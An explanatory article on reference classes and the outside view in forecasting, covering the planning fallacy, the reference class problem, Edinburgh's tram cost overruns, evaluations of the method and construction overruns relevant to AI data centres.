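# Choosing reference classes for AI deployment timelines and safety project outcomes

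## What reference classes are and how forecasters use them

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar to a new one and uses to predict it. An insurer pricing a policy for a 40-year-old driver looks at the claims of other drivers of that age. The share of those drivers who had an accident within the year is a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in the class. Forecasters who work on artificial intelligence (AI) have few completed cases from their own field, so they often borrow classes from construction, earlier technologies, scientific research and legislation. They use these classes to estimate how fast companies will deploy AI systems, whether projects to make those systems safe will reach their goals, and whether AI regulation will start on schedule.

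A project can belong to several reference classes with different success rates, which makes it hard to borrow a rate from any one of them. For example, a forecaster might be asked whether a team of four with a three-year grant will build a working tool that detects when an AI model is deceiving its user. This is a software project, with a specification and a deadline. It is also basic research, since nobody knows whether a reliable detector is possible, and it is a grant to a small team. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 60% of past software projects met their goals on time, against 15% of basic research projects and 40% of grants to small teams. Even if all three figures are right, the forecaster still has to decide how to get a forecast from them. The classes may also define success differently. A software project succeeds when the customer accepts the program, while a research team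 might count a paper showing that its original idea was wrong.

The team would probably consult none of these records. It would split the work into stages, guess the length of each and add them up. That is an inside view, a forecast built from the details of the case. An outside view starts from the results of similar cases and at first ignores the details of this one. In *Intuitive Prediction*, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) made a corresponding distinction between "singular" information about the case at hand and "distributional" information about how similar cases turned out. They reported that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable and distributional information is available.

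### The curriculum committee

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he assembled in the 1970s to write a curriculum and textbook on judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools. After about a year of weekly meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus and a couple of chapters. Kahneman then asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He next asked Seymour Fox, a team member and expert on curriculum development, how long other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch had needed from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. He could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared, Fox rated it slightly below average.

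The team carried on as if nothing had happened. It finished the book eight years later, after Kahneman had left the country and the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used it.

Fox's written estimate was in the same optimistic range as everyone else's. He knew the history of other teams but hadn't connected it with his forecast until Kahneman asked about them. Kahneman asked specifically about teams at a comparable stage, one year in. A count of every team that had ever started would have described a different class, because it would have included teams that collapsed in the first months.

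The story is weak evidence for the outside view. The base rate came from one man's memory, not a list of teams, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the forecast "surely a fluke". The retellings also differ slightly. The 1993 version by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces, changes Fox's 40% to "an even chance of failure". Experiments give somewhat better support. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, by the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2006), describes one in which new college students predicted how they would perform relative to others in their major. On average, they expected to beat 84% of their peers. A second group first answered questions about their own and their peers' entrance scores, and their average rating was 20% lower. That was still too high, but a mild reminder of the reference class had made the predictions considerably more accurate.

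The committee's error is what Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate the time, cost and risk of one's own plans even when similar plans overran. They explain it partly by planners' habit of dismissing each possible disturbance because it is unlikely, even when there are many of them. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike occurs, the weather holds, and so on. With ten independent disturbances at 5% apiece, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Adding a margin for slippage (actual duration minus planned duration) rarely helps enough, because people anchor on the original figure and adjust too little. Wishful thinking may contribute, but Kahneman and Tversky observed that the fallacy often occurs even where planners are penalized for underestimating.

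People who forecast AI now use "outside view" to mean much more than this. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed uses he had heard in conversation, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and complained that people were trusting the other methods because of the good record of reference classes. He also distinguished reference classes from analogies, which can rest on a single case and a loose similarity. Some readers defended the broader usage, and one argued that reasoning from patterns does differ from reasoning about mechanisms. That may be so, but the experiment with the students is evidence for consulting a class of similar cases, not for deferring to experts or distrusting strange claims.

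### The reference class problem

A forecast from a base rate has the shape of a syllogism:

1. 40% of grants to small teams met their goal.
2. This project is a grant to a small team.
3. Therefore the probability that this project will meet its goal is 40%.

In an ordinary syllogism, true premises guarantee the conclusion. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates is mortal, whatever else is true of him. In a statistical syllogism, a different set of true premises can lead to a different conclusion. If we replace "grants to small teams" with "basic research projects", both premises are still true, but the conclusion is now 15%. This is the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data alone don't determine which one to use.

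In *The Logic of Chance* (1876), the logician John Venn observed that every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the probability that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. The death rates of fifty-year-olds, of Englishmen and of consumptives all apply to Smith, but they differ.

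Hans Reichenbach, who named the reference class problem, held that a probability is a frequency, so he had to say which frequency counts for a single event. His rule, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wesley Salmon*, was to take "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics". For John Smith, a fifty-year-old English consumptive, that would be the class of all fifty-year-old English consumptives, if there are reliable statistics on them. Each added detail brings the class closer to the case but leaves fewer members in it, until only the case itself remains, and the rule sets no minimum number of members for a reliable statistic. The rule also fails when neither of two available classes is narrower than the other, which is very common. A forecaster may have good figures for software projects and for basic research, but none for projects that are both. Reichenbach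 is usually read as holding that no inference is then possible, but Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach’s Reference Class Problem* disputes that conclusion.

Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon worried that very narrow classes leave too little evidence, and recommended "the broadest homogeneous reference class" instead. A class is homogeneous when no further fact about its members would change the rate. If small teams that start with a working prototype succeed more often than those that start without one, then "grants to small teams" is not homogeneous and the forecaster should divide it. If a team's city makes no difference, the forecaster should keep the cities together for the larger sample. This is a better guide than narrowness because it separates the details that matter from those that don't. But applying it requires knowing which facts matter, and forecasters usually don't.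 Salmon acknowledged that people often suspect a class is mixed but have to treat it as homogeneous, because they either know no way to divide it or find the work impractical.

The philosopher J. Alberto Coffa went further, according to *Comments on ‘Hempel's ambiguity’ by J. Alberto Coffa* (Salmon 1974). He held that homogeneous classes do not exist outside trivial cases, such as a class whose every member has the property in question. On this view, whenever a class has a success rate between 0 and 100%, some further fact separates the successes from the failures. If Coffa is right, no real set of projects satisfies Salmon's rule, and a forecaster can only ask which of the available classes comes closest.

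In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies does not avoid the reference class problem. Versions of the other main interpretations, which treat probability as a ratio of equally possible cases, a degree of evidential support, a physical tendency or a personal degree of belief, run into their own forms of it. Most working forecasters would say they hold the last of these views. Someone who says "I am 40% confident" has not claimed that any class has a rate of 40%. But if that confidence is to be based on past experience, the person still has to decide which experience to use, and so has to choose among software, research and small grants. Hájek's argument does not provide a rule for making that choice.

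Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning* that statistical methods can reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual prediction. In a 2023 interview that the blog Conversable Economist quotes, Kahneman advised picking more than one class and looking at the statistics of each. If they roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they disagree, the forecaster has more thinking to do.

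### From a class to a forecast

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a procedure. Flyvbjerg developed it for construction and transport, and the British government adopted it for large transport schemes in 2004. It has three steps:

1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough to be comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the distribution of results in that class, such as how far each project overran its budget or schedule.
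3. Compare the new project with the distribution to find its most likely result.

The whole reference class problem arises in the first step, choosing the class, and manuals acknowledge this. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls the step "both art and science" and adds that obtaining projects with valid data takes the most time. Kahneman and Tversky made the useful suggestion of comparing a different quantity. The costs of developing a new drug and a new aircraft are hard to compare, but their percentage cost overruns are easier to compare because they depend less on the technology than on how realistic the planners were. This is the main reason a forecaster might hope to learn about AI projects from railway projects.

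An invented example illustrates the second step. A funder has records of ten finished projects, with schedule overruns of −5% (finished early), 0%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 60%, 100% and 250%. The funder wants an end date for a new project planned to take 36 months. A P50 estimate has a 50% chance of not being exceeded, and P80 and P90 estimates have 80% and 90% chances. Five of the ten projects overran by 20% or less, so the uplift (the percentage the funder adds to the plan) for a P50 is 20%.

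| Estimate | Past projects within it | Uplift | End date for a 36-month plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 5 of 10 | 20% | 43 months |
| P80 | 8 of 10 | 60% | 58 months |
| P90 | 9 of 10 | 100% | 72 months |

Which row to use depends on what happens if the estimate is wrong. Flyvbjerg recommends the P50 for an investor with many projects, who can offset overruns on some with savings on others, and the P80 or P90 for a project that stands alone and has no further money to draw on. The average is a poor substitute for either. Here it is 51%, far above the P50, but it would be 29% without the single project that overran by 250%. A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are common enough to dominate the average, and ten cases from such a class are far too few to estimate the P90 well.

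All ten projects finished. Suppose that four more teams in the same records gave up. Half of the fourteen teams would then have finished with an overrun of 40% or less, so the P50 would move from 43 months to 50. There would be no P80, because only ten of the fourteen teams, or 71%, finished. Similarly, 40% of Fox's curriculum teams never finished, so there was no date by which a team like Kahneman's had an 80% chance of being done. Flyvbjerg built his classes from completed projects, which is reasonable for roads and railways because governments seldom abandon them half-built, but a class of research projects needs to include the failures.

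The third step raises the question of how far to let the details of the case back in. Kahneman and Tversky wanted to keep them, in proportion to their worth. They proposed that the forecaster first make an intuitive estimate and then pull it towards the class average:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions of this kind and what happened. The forecast is the class average if those predictions have been worthless (ρ = 0) and the intuitive estimate if they have been perfect (ρ = 1). In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its type sell 4,000 on average. The publisher believes he could pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a ρ of roughly 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800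 copies.

Knowing about the case does even less to narrow the range of likely results. Under standard assumptions, the range for a single case is √(1 − ρ²) times as wide as the range for the class, so a ρ of 0.4, which many forecasters would be glad to have, makes it only 8% narrower.

Flyvbjerg is stricter, and would allow a lower uplift only where managers have evidence that they estimate significantly better than their colleagues did in the reference class. The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) warns that an adjustment without objective evidence may let optimism back in at the last step. This seems right for most planners, since the planners of the projects that overran also thought their projects were different. But the rule assumes that the reference class fits the project. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some questions are essentially unique, with little or no distributional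 information to consult, and gave the example of predicting when an effective cure for leukemia would be found. Flyvbjerg likewise grants that the right class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that no record can predict a result outside all precedent. His method works best on projects that are new to the people running them but use well-known technology, which describes a company building its first data centre but not a team trying to detect deception in AI models.

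### Optimism and misrepresentation

A record of overruns shows how far forecasts missed but not why, and the reason matters to anyone applying the record to another field. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, distinguishes two causes. Optimism bias is an unintended error towards favourable forecasts, which the planners themselves believe. Strategic misrepresentation is the deliberate use of favourable forecasts to win approval or money. Both differ from lack of skill. Flyvbjerg reasons that if bad data or crude models were to blame, the errors would scatter around zero and shrink as methods improved. In transport, however, costs exceeded forecasts far more often than they fell below them, and the forecasts did not improve over the seventy years for which he had data.

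Kahneman and Flyvbjerg at first disagreed about what caused overruns. Lovallo and Kahneman attributed them to optimism in a 2003 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, and Flyvbjerg replied in the same magazine that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts. He thought experts who were merely optimistic would have learned from decades of overruns. Kahneman and Lovallo answered that one cannot assume people learn from their own mistakes, let alone from those of others. They seem right on this point, since either cause would produce steady overruns. Testimony is stronger evidence for misrepresentation. A consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates always came out too low, and the engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

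The two men eventually agreed that optimism and misrepresentation both cause errors, and that the mix depends on political and organisational pressure. When little is at stake, optimism causes most of the error. As pressure rises, misrepresentation also contributes, and Flyvbjerg expects it to be the main source of error in the largest projects.

A base rate for overruns partly reflects the incentives of the people who wrote the plans. Suppose that rail projects overran by 40%, and that much of this came from cities lowering their estimates to win a national grant over other cities. A forecaster who adds 40% to an AI laboratory's private schedule, which nobody wrote to win anything, will probably overcorrect. The same adjustment may suit a grant application better, because the applicants are also competing for money, though for far smaller sums and with less attention from their superiors.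 A company that announces a launch date to investors has a reason to name an early one, so its date could slip by more than its engineers' private estimate would. For a law's start date, the pressure may come mostly after the date is set, from firms that want more time to comply. Before using a record, a forecaster needs to know who made the original estimates and what they stood to gain, and to ask the same about the new plan.

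## The Edinburgh trams: how the choice of class changed the forecast

In December 2007 the City of Edinburgh Council approved a £498 million tram line from the airport to Newhaven, on the city's northern shore, and planned to open it in early 2011. Trams began running in May 2014 on a shorter line that ended at York Place, in the city centre. That line cost £776 million, an overrun of 52% after allowing for inflation.

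The planners could choose from several reference classes, which gave very different forecasts. For the public inquiry into the project, Flyvbjerg and his colleague Alexander Budzier reviewed the planning documents. Their *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* sets out which class the planners used at each stage and how they adjusted its figures. Flyvbjerg was not neutral, since he had helped compile the rail data that the planners passed over, but the calculations are simple enough for anyone to redo.

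### The official uplifts

By 2004 British planners had two official sets of uplifts. The consultancy Mott MacDonald had reviewed 50 completed public projects for the Treasury in 2002 and given each type of project an upper and a lower uplift. A planner starts from the upper figure and may reduce it towards the lower one as the team shows that it is managing its risks. Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI then compiled the results of 260 transport projects for the Department for Transport. Their uplifts are percentiles, so each one comes with a probability. Flyvbjerg lists both sets:

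| Type of project | Compiled for | Uplift on estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Transport | 15% at P50, 32% at P80 |
| Rail, including trams | Transport | 40% at P50, 57% at P80 |
| Bridges and tunnels | Transport | 23% at P50, 55% at P80 |
| Standard civil engineering | Treasury | 3% to 44% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | Treasury | 6% to 66% |
| Buildings | Treasury | 4% to 51% |
| IT | Treasury | 10% to 200% |

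The Treasury ranges have no probabilities attached, and the one for IT is wide enough to justify almost any budget.

The first recorded use of the transport uplifts was in Edinburgh, in October 2004. The city was planning two tram lines, and a committee of the Scottish Parliament had asked the engineering firm Arup to review the case for Line 2. The promoter, a council-owned company called Transport Initiatives Edinburgh (TIE), had a base estimate of £255 million and had added 25% for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Arup multiplied the same base by 1.40 and 1.57, and got £357 million at P50 and £400 million at P80. TIE's total was below even the P50 figure. Arup thought its own figures were probably too low, because the rail data measured overruns from the decision to build and Line 2 was still at a much earlier stage.

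### Three road projects

The Parliament therefore had a forecast from a class of 46 rail projects before TIE wrote its draft outline business case of May 2005. TIE instead used only the Treasury figures, and it asked Mott MacDonald to confirm that the tram was standard civil engineering, although official guidance classed light rail as non-standard. The non-standard class had 13 projects and an upper uplift of 66%. The standard class had an upper uplift of 44% and consisted of three road schemes: bypasses at Newbury and Derby, and a section of the M60 motorway.

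TIE argued that the 13 non-standard projects did not reflect Britain's 40 years of experience in building light rail. That may be true, but it supports using a class of light-rail projects, not forecasting a tramway as if it were a bypass. A tramway runs down city streets, so builders first have to move the pipes and cables underneath. In Edinburgh, contractors had moved 40,000 metres of them by November 2009 and still had 10,000 metres to go.

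TIE's outline business case also compared Edinburgh with seven light-rail schemes, in Dublin, Nottingham, Manchester, Sheffield, the West Midlands, London's Docklands and Croydon, and found no overrun above 25%. Seven cases are too few to show much about bad outcomes, even though this looks like the most relevant class. If one light-rail project in five overran by more than 25%, a sample of seven would contain no such project about 21% of the time (0.8⁷). The comparison also measured overruns from the award of the construction contract, so it left out any increase between the decision to build and that award.

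The classes give these forecasts for each £100 million of base estimate:

| Reference class | Past projects | Uplift | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rail in Britain and Ireland | 7 | up to 25% | up to £125m |
| Standard civil engineering | 3 | 44% (upper) | £144m |
| Non-standard civil engineering | 13 | 66% (upper) | £166m |
| Rail, P50 | 46 | 40% | £140m |
| Rail, P80 | 46 | 57% | £157m |

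TIE had £154 million of funding for every £100 million of base estimate, which it described as 54% headroom. This was ten percentage points more than the road class required, but less than the non-standard class required. It was also slightly less than the P80 for rail, so the rail data implied a chance of about 20%, or a little more, that the project would run out of money.

TIE told its funders that it was more than 95% certain to stay within the funding. This figure came from an inside view. The team had listed 237 risks, guessed the likelihood and cost of each, and combined them in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of random combinations to see how the total varies. The simulation gave a P95 of 22%, well inside the headroom, compared with 80% for the 46 rail projects.

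### How the uplift fell to zero

TIE then cut the road class's 44% uplift to 24%. Mott MacDonald had broken each uplift down by cause, so that a team could deduct a cause's share once it had clear evidence that it was managing the risk. TIE justified its deductions by citing progress "to varying degrees" in managing all 237 risks. Arup warned that the way TIE averaged these deductions had probably made the uplift too low. By the end of 2006 TIE was arguing that its procurement strategy would reduce optimism bias to nearly zero by the time it signed the contracts, and the business cases of 2006 and 2007 included no uplift for optimism.

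These deductions are flawed because the teams in the reference class managed their risks too. They presumably had risk lists, experienced managers and procurement strategies, and their projects still overran. TIE could not have shown in 2005 that it would do better, since it had built nothing yet. Its largest claim, about procurement, also contradicted the data it was using. Mott MacDonald attributed only 2% of the optimism in non-standard projects to procurement, so perfect procurement would have reduced the 66% uplift by 1.3 percentage points.

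TIE had a further argument. Official guidance for a final business case called for the average result of the team's own risk analysis plus an uplift of 6%. TIE budgeted at the P90 of its analysis instead and maintained that this was the larger sum. Flyvbjerg and Budzier checked the claim with figures from December 2007, which covered the main line and a planned branch:

1. The base estimate was £528.4 million and the average risk allowance was £38.6 million, which makes £567.0 million.
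2. An uplift of 6% on £567.0 million is £34.0 million.
3. The official allowance was therefore £38.6 million + £34.0 million = £72.6 million.
4. TIE's P90 allowance was £51.6 million, £21 million less.

Even if the claim had been true, a P90 is only as reliable as the distribution it is calculated from. TIE's P90 for delay was 21 days.

The guidance was partly to blame because it let planners reduce the uplift to 6% at the final business case, although Flyvbjerg and COWI had measured their rail overruns, with a P50 of 40%, from that same stage. A team that followed the rules exactly would have allowed £72.6 million on a base of £528.4 million, or about 14%.

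Choosing roads over non-standard projects lowered the starting uplift by 22 points, and the later adjustments removed the remaining 44. TIE chose a poor class, but the adjustments distorted the forecast more. By December 2007 the base estimate for the main line had risen to £449 million, against £545 million of funding, so the real headroom was 21%. (The business case gave 29%, partly because it calculated its risk allowance on construction costs alone.) The P50 from the rail class would have been £449 million × 1.40, or £629 million. This suggests that the project the council approved was more likely than not to exceed its funding.

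In February 2009, a week before track-laying was due to start on Princes Street, a dispute broke out over reports that the contractors wanted another £50–80 million. TIE had designed the contracts to pass this kind of risk to the contractors. A year later, TIE told the council that it was unlikely to finish the line for £545 million, and TIE was disbanded in August 2011.

The final overrun of 52% falls between the P50 and P80 of the rail class, so it was fairly ordinary for a rail project, though it understates the problem because the line built was shorter than planned. The trams were also three years late, which was more unusual. TIE's seven light-rail schemes had typically run three to six months late, and the Treasury's upper uplift for the duration of non-standard works was 25%, or about ten months on Edinburgh's 39-month programme. A class that gives a reasonable forecast of cost may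 not give one of delay, so a forecaster who wants a completion date has to check how late the projects in the class finished.

### The extension to Newhaven

When the council returned to the missing section, from York Place to Newhaven, it commissioned its own reference class forecast. Budzier led the work and Flyvbjerg supervised it. Oxford Global Projects' *Reference Class Forecast for the York Place to Newhaven Project* began with 152 light-rail projects from around the world and tested whether to divide them. Overruns did not differ significantly by region, length or date of approval, but they did differ between new lines and extensions, so the firm removed the new lines, leaving 89 projects.

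This is close to what Salmon recommended, which was to divide a class only by facts that change the rate. The evidence for the division was strong for delays (p < 0.001) but borderline for costs (p = 0.05), and a forecaster who runs several tests should expect an occasional borderline result by chance. Flyvbjerg and Budzier started with light rail alone for Newhaven, although they had told the inquiry that light rail was statistically similar to other rail and that using it alone would throw away valuable information.

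The base estimate was £164 million, and the 89 projects gave these results:

| Estimate | Cost uplift | Total cost | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| P50 | 17% | £192m | July 2023 |
| P80 | 57% | £258m | November 2024 |
| P90 | 86% | £305m | February 2026 |
| P95 | 104% | £335m | November 2026 |

The council had set aside £43 million for contingencies, an uplift of 26%, bringing the budget to £207 million. Of the 89 past projects, 61% had stayed within that uplift, so Oxford Global Project concluded that the budget was more likely to be sufficient than not. The older class of 46 rail projects would have led to the opposite conclusion, because its P50 uplift of 40% gives £230 million, which is over the budget. At P80 the choice of class hardly mattered, since both give an uplift of 57%.

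The forecasters also considered whether Newhaven was less risky than the projects in the class. The council had fixed the route, investigated the ground and brought in contractors early, and the first project had already moved some of the pipes and cables. Oxford Global Projects told the council that these steps might justify more confidence, but it did not change the uplifts because it could not quantify the effect. That was sensible, since TIE had also counted on early contractor involvement in 2007. The pipe and cable work was better evidence of lower risk because it was already done.

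The extension opened in June 2023, and the council reported that the project had stayed within its £207 million budget. This was a much better result than the first line's, but the budget had a 61% chance of holding, so the result is weak evidence about whether the 89 projects were the right class. The two stages together cost roughly £980 million, about twice what the council had approved in 2007 for the same route, though inflation explains part of the difference.

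Choosing a class this way requires a lot of data. Oxford Global Projects could check whether extensions differ from new lines because it had 152 finished projects to sort. Someone forecasting an AI project may have only a handful, and would then have to choose the class by judgment, as TIE did.

### Tests of the method

Two tram lines are too few to show whether reference class forecasting improves accuracy in general. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, used real project data to compare it with Monte Carlo simulation and with earned value management, which extrapolates from the work done and the money spent so far. Reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time.

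Most tests of this kind compare the results of finished projects with what the class would have predicted. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, objected that such tests provide little evidence about forecasts that officials make while competing for money, and looked instead at what happened after the British government made the method compulsory. Park's sample was 39 British transport projects that cost over $100 million, won approval after 2003 and finished before 2019. Their average overrun was 5%, compared with 38% in Mott MacDonald's review, which predates the change. The budgets were set at P50, and 62% of the projects stayed within them.

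That is an impressive drop, but some of it probably comes from a difference in reference class. Mott MacDonald had reviewed many kinds of public project, while 35 of Park's 39 were roads, and roads overran by only about 20% on average in Flyvbjerg's data. The measured overrun also falls automatically when the budget rises. A road that costs £130 million overruns a £100 million budget by 30%, but the official uplift of 15% raises the budget to £115 million and reduces the overrun to 13%. The uplift is meant to make the forecast more accurate in this way, but it doesn't make the road cheaper.

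Individual results still varied widely, from 58% under budget to 176% over. Their standard deviation was 40 percentage points, compared with 30 for the roads in Flyvbjerg's earlier data. The uplift seems to have corrected the average error without making it easier to tell which projects would go wrong. The 62% represents 24 of 39 projects. If the true chance of staying within budget were 50%, a result at least that good would occur about one time in ten, so the figure is consistent with accurate P50 budgets and is not a sign that the method beat its target.

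Park's second comparison is more convincing because it compares projects from the same years. The United States did not adopt the method, and its planners used Monte Carlo simulation to set budgets at P70. Of 68 American projects, only 53% stayed within budget, significantly fewer than the 70% expected (p = 0.002). The American budgets were exceeded more often than the British ones, even though they should have been safer. However, the two countries differ in other ways, and when Park adjusted the British budgets to P70 and compared only roads, the difference in average overrun was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.085). Both samples also left out cancelled projects.

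Park counted every British project as a user of the method because the rules required it. But TIE worked under similar rules and dropped its uplift before construction began, so Park's study tests the effect of requiring the method, including any evasion and bargaining. A government deciding whether to impose the method may find that more useful than knowing the effect of using it.

The best-known case against reference class forecasting comes from Danish railways. In January 2009 the Danish Parliament granted Rail Net Denmark, which runs the country's rail infrastructure, 23.6 billion kroner to replace all its signalling systems. Rail Net Denmark had used the method to set the budget. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) describes what followed. In November 2015 Rail Net Denmark admitted that the work was harder than expected, and its chief executive, its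 finance chief and the programme's director resigned soon afterwards. Over the next two years the new management announced that the project would use its entire reserve of 4.3 billion kroner, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned.

Themsen concludes that the method does not produce accurate estimates, because people cannot estimate without the biases it is supposed to remove. One project is too little evidence for that. Even an excellent P80 budget is exceeded one time in five, and here management expected to use up the reserve but had not announced that it would exceed it. The project failed more clearly on its schedule and specification. A forecast that covers only cost is limited because a team under pressure can protect its budget by finishing late or doing less, and a record of cost overruns will then make the project look better than it was.

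Overall, the tests favour the method, at least for correcting an average bias in familiar kinds of construction. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) says that a dozen independent evaluations support it. Chantal Cantarelli, a co-author of that paper, was more cautious in a later review with Davis and colleagues, *Reference class forecasting*, which acknowledges that questions remain about the method's validity, its limitations and where it applies.

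### The dispute over the data

The paper by Flyvbjerg and colleagues was a reply to an unusually hostile attack on the 2002 study that underlies much of Flyvbjerg's later work. The study covered 258 transport projects in 20 countries and found that 86% had overrun, with an average overrun of 28% across the whole sample. In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who work on construction management at Australian universities, compared the study's conclusions to fake news. If they are right, the record from which British planners took their uplifts is unreliable.

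One of their complaints, quoted in Forster (2018), *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, is that 258 projects could not represent the many thousands that governments had built over the period. They also called comparing estimates across decades and legal systems "nonsensical". Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the size of the population hardly matters. A poll of Iceland needs as many respondents as a poll of the United States. They also pointed out that the original study had called its sample unrepresentative. It had used every project with reliable data, and they argued that this made overruns look smaller than they were, because managers of bad projects have reason to hide their figures. Later datasets, the largest with 2,062 projects, gave similar results.

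They are right about sample size, but neither statistical significance nor a larger sample collected in the same way makes up for an unrepresentative sample. The argument that the bias makes overruns look smaller is plausible but unproven. Outsiders cannot easily check it, because many sources gave their data on condition that the researchers keep it confidential.

The critics' alternative data have worse problems. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui cited a study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, in which only 34% of projects overran. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that the institute had no early cost data for 68% of its projects and assumed that none of these had overrun at that stage. It had also removed 56 projects with very large overruns from a set of 542. Among 51 projects whose figures the institute's researchers had collected by hand, 65% overran and the average overrun was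 52%. Love's earlier work had found overruns in 55 of 58 Australian projects.

The disagreement is partly about which budget to measure overruns from. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui prefer the budget at the signing of the contract, which gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg and colleagues use the budget at the decision to build, because they want to know whether the decision-makers had accurate information. Both are legitimate, as the reply acknowledges, if the forecaster measures the new project from the same point. TIE did not do this when it compared a tram line that nobody had yet approved with seven schemes measured from the contract.

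The two sides also disagree about why costs grow. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say the main reason is that projects change between the first plan and completion, and that Flyvbjerg leaves out this ordinary explanation when he offers only error or lying as causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues accept that changes in scope raise costs, but they say the root cause is that planners habitually underestimate these changes. They also repeat Flyvbjerg's argument that honest errors would scatter around zero.

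This last argument is weaker than it looks, because unforeseen events on a building site mostly add work. Crews find unmapped pipes far more often than they find that mapped pipes are already gone, so planners who leave out what they cannot foresee will produce low estimates even if they are neither lying nor especially hopeful. Planners' own testimony is better evidence of deception, though it does not show how common deception was. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) replied in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, where they argued that the evidence for the planning fallacy, too, came from flawed methods.

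A forecaster can use the uplifts without knowing what caused the old overruns, provided the same causes will affect the new project. The cause matters more when the record comes from another field. Rail overruns are of little use for forecasting software projects if buried pipes caused them, but more useful if they happened because planners everywhere underestimate how much their plans will change.

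Both sides also used the Edinburgh trams as evidence. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui argued that planners had applied reference class forecasting there and it had failed. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that a P80 forecast should be exceeded one time in five, and that the planners had abandoned the method anyway. The second point is stronger, because TIE's final budget included no uplift from any reference class.

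## AI data centres and the record of large construction projects

Companies run AI models in data centres, which hold tens of thousands of specialised chips and the equipment to power and cool them. A data centre has a budget and an opening date like any other construction project, so Flyvbjerg's records apply more directly to data centres than to any other part of AI deployment.

### Overruns by type of project

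Flyvbjerg's database has grown to more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, 91.5% of them went over budget, over schedule or both, and 8.5% met both targets. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) found that only 51% of 11,011 projects, of 23 types, went over budget. If the two figures describe the same projects, about five in six of those that kept to their budgets were late.

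The differences between project types are large. The cost figures below are from that paper, and the schedule figures are from *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019), which gives no schedule figures for IT or buildings.

| Type of project | Projects (cost data) | Mean cost overrun | Share over budget by more than 50% | Mean schedule overrun |
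|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% | 65% |
| IT | 5,360 | 73% | 18% | no figure |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% | no figure |
| Fossil-fuel power | 136 | 18% | 15% | 36% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% | 22% |
| Power lines | 50 | 8% | 4% | 8% |
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% | 0% |

### Why the average misleads for IT

Percival's *When IT Projects Go Wild* summarises a 2025 paper by Flyvbjerg's group in which IT projects overran their budgets by 73% on average, although only 41% of them went over budget. The worst 18% overran by an average of 453%, which contributes about 82 percentage points (0.18 × 453) to the overall average. Since 82 is more than 73, the other projects must have finished roughly 10% under budget on average.

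Uplifts taken from this record are zero at P50, because fewer than half the projects overran, and just under 50% at P80. The mean overrun is higher than both. An earlier sample of 1,471 IT projects was skewed in the same way. Its mean overrun was 27%, with one project in six overrunning by 200% on average (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011, *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think*). The mean in the newer record is nearly three times as high. The mix of projects may have changed, but a mean that depends on a few extreme cases also varies a lot between samples.

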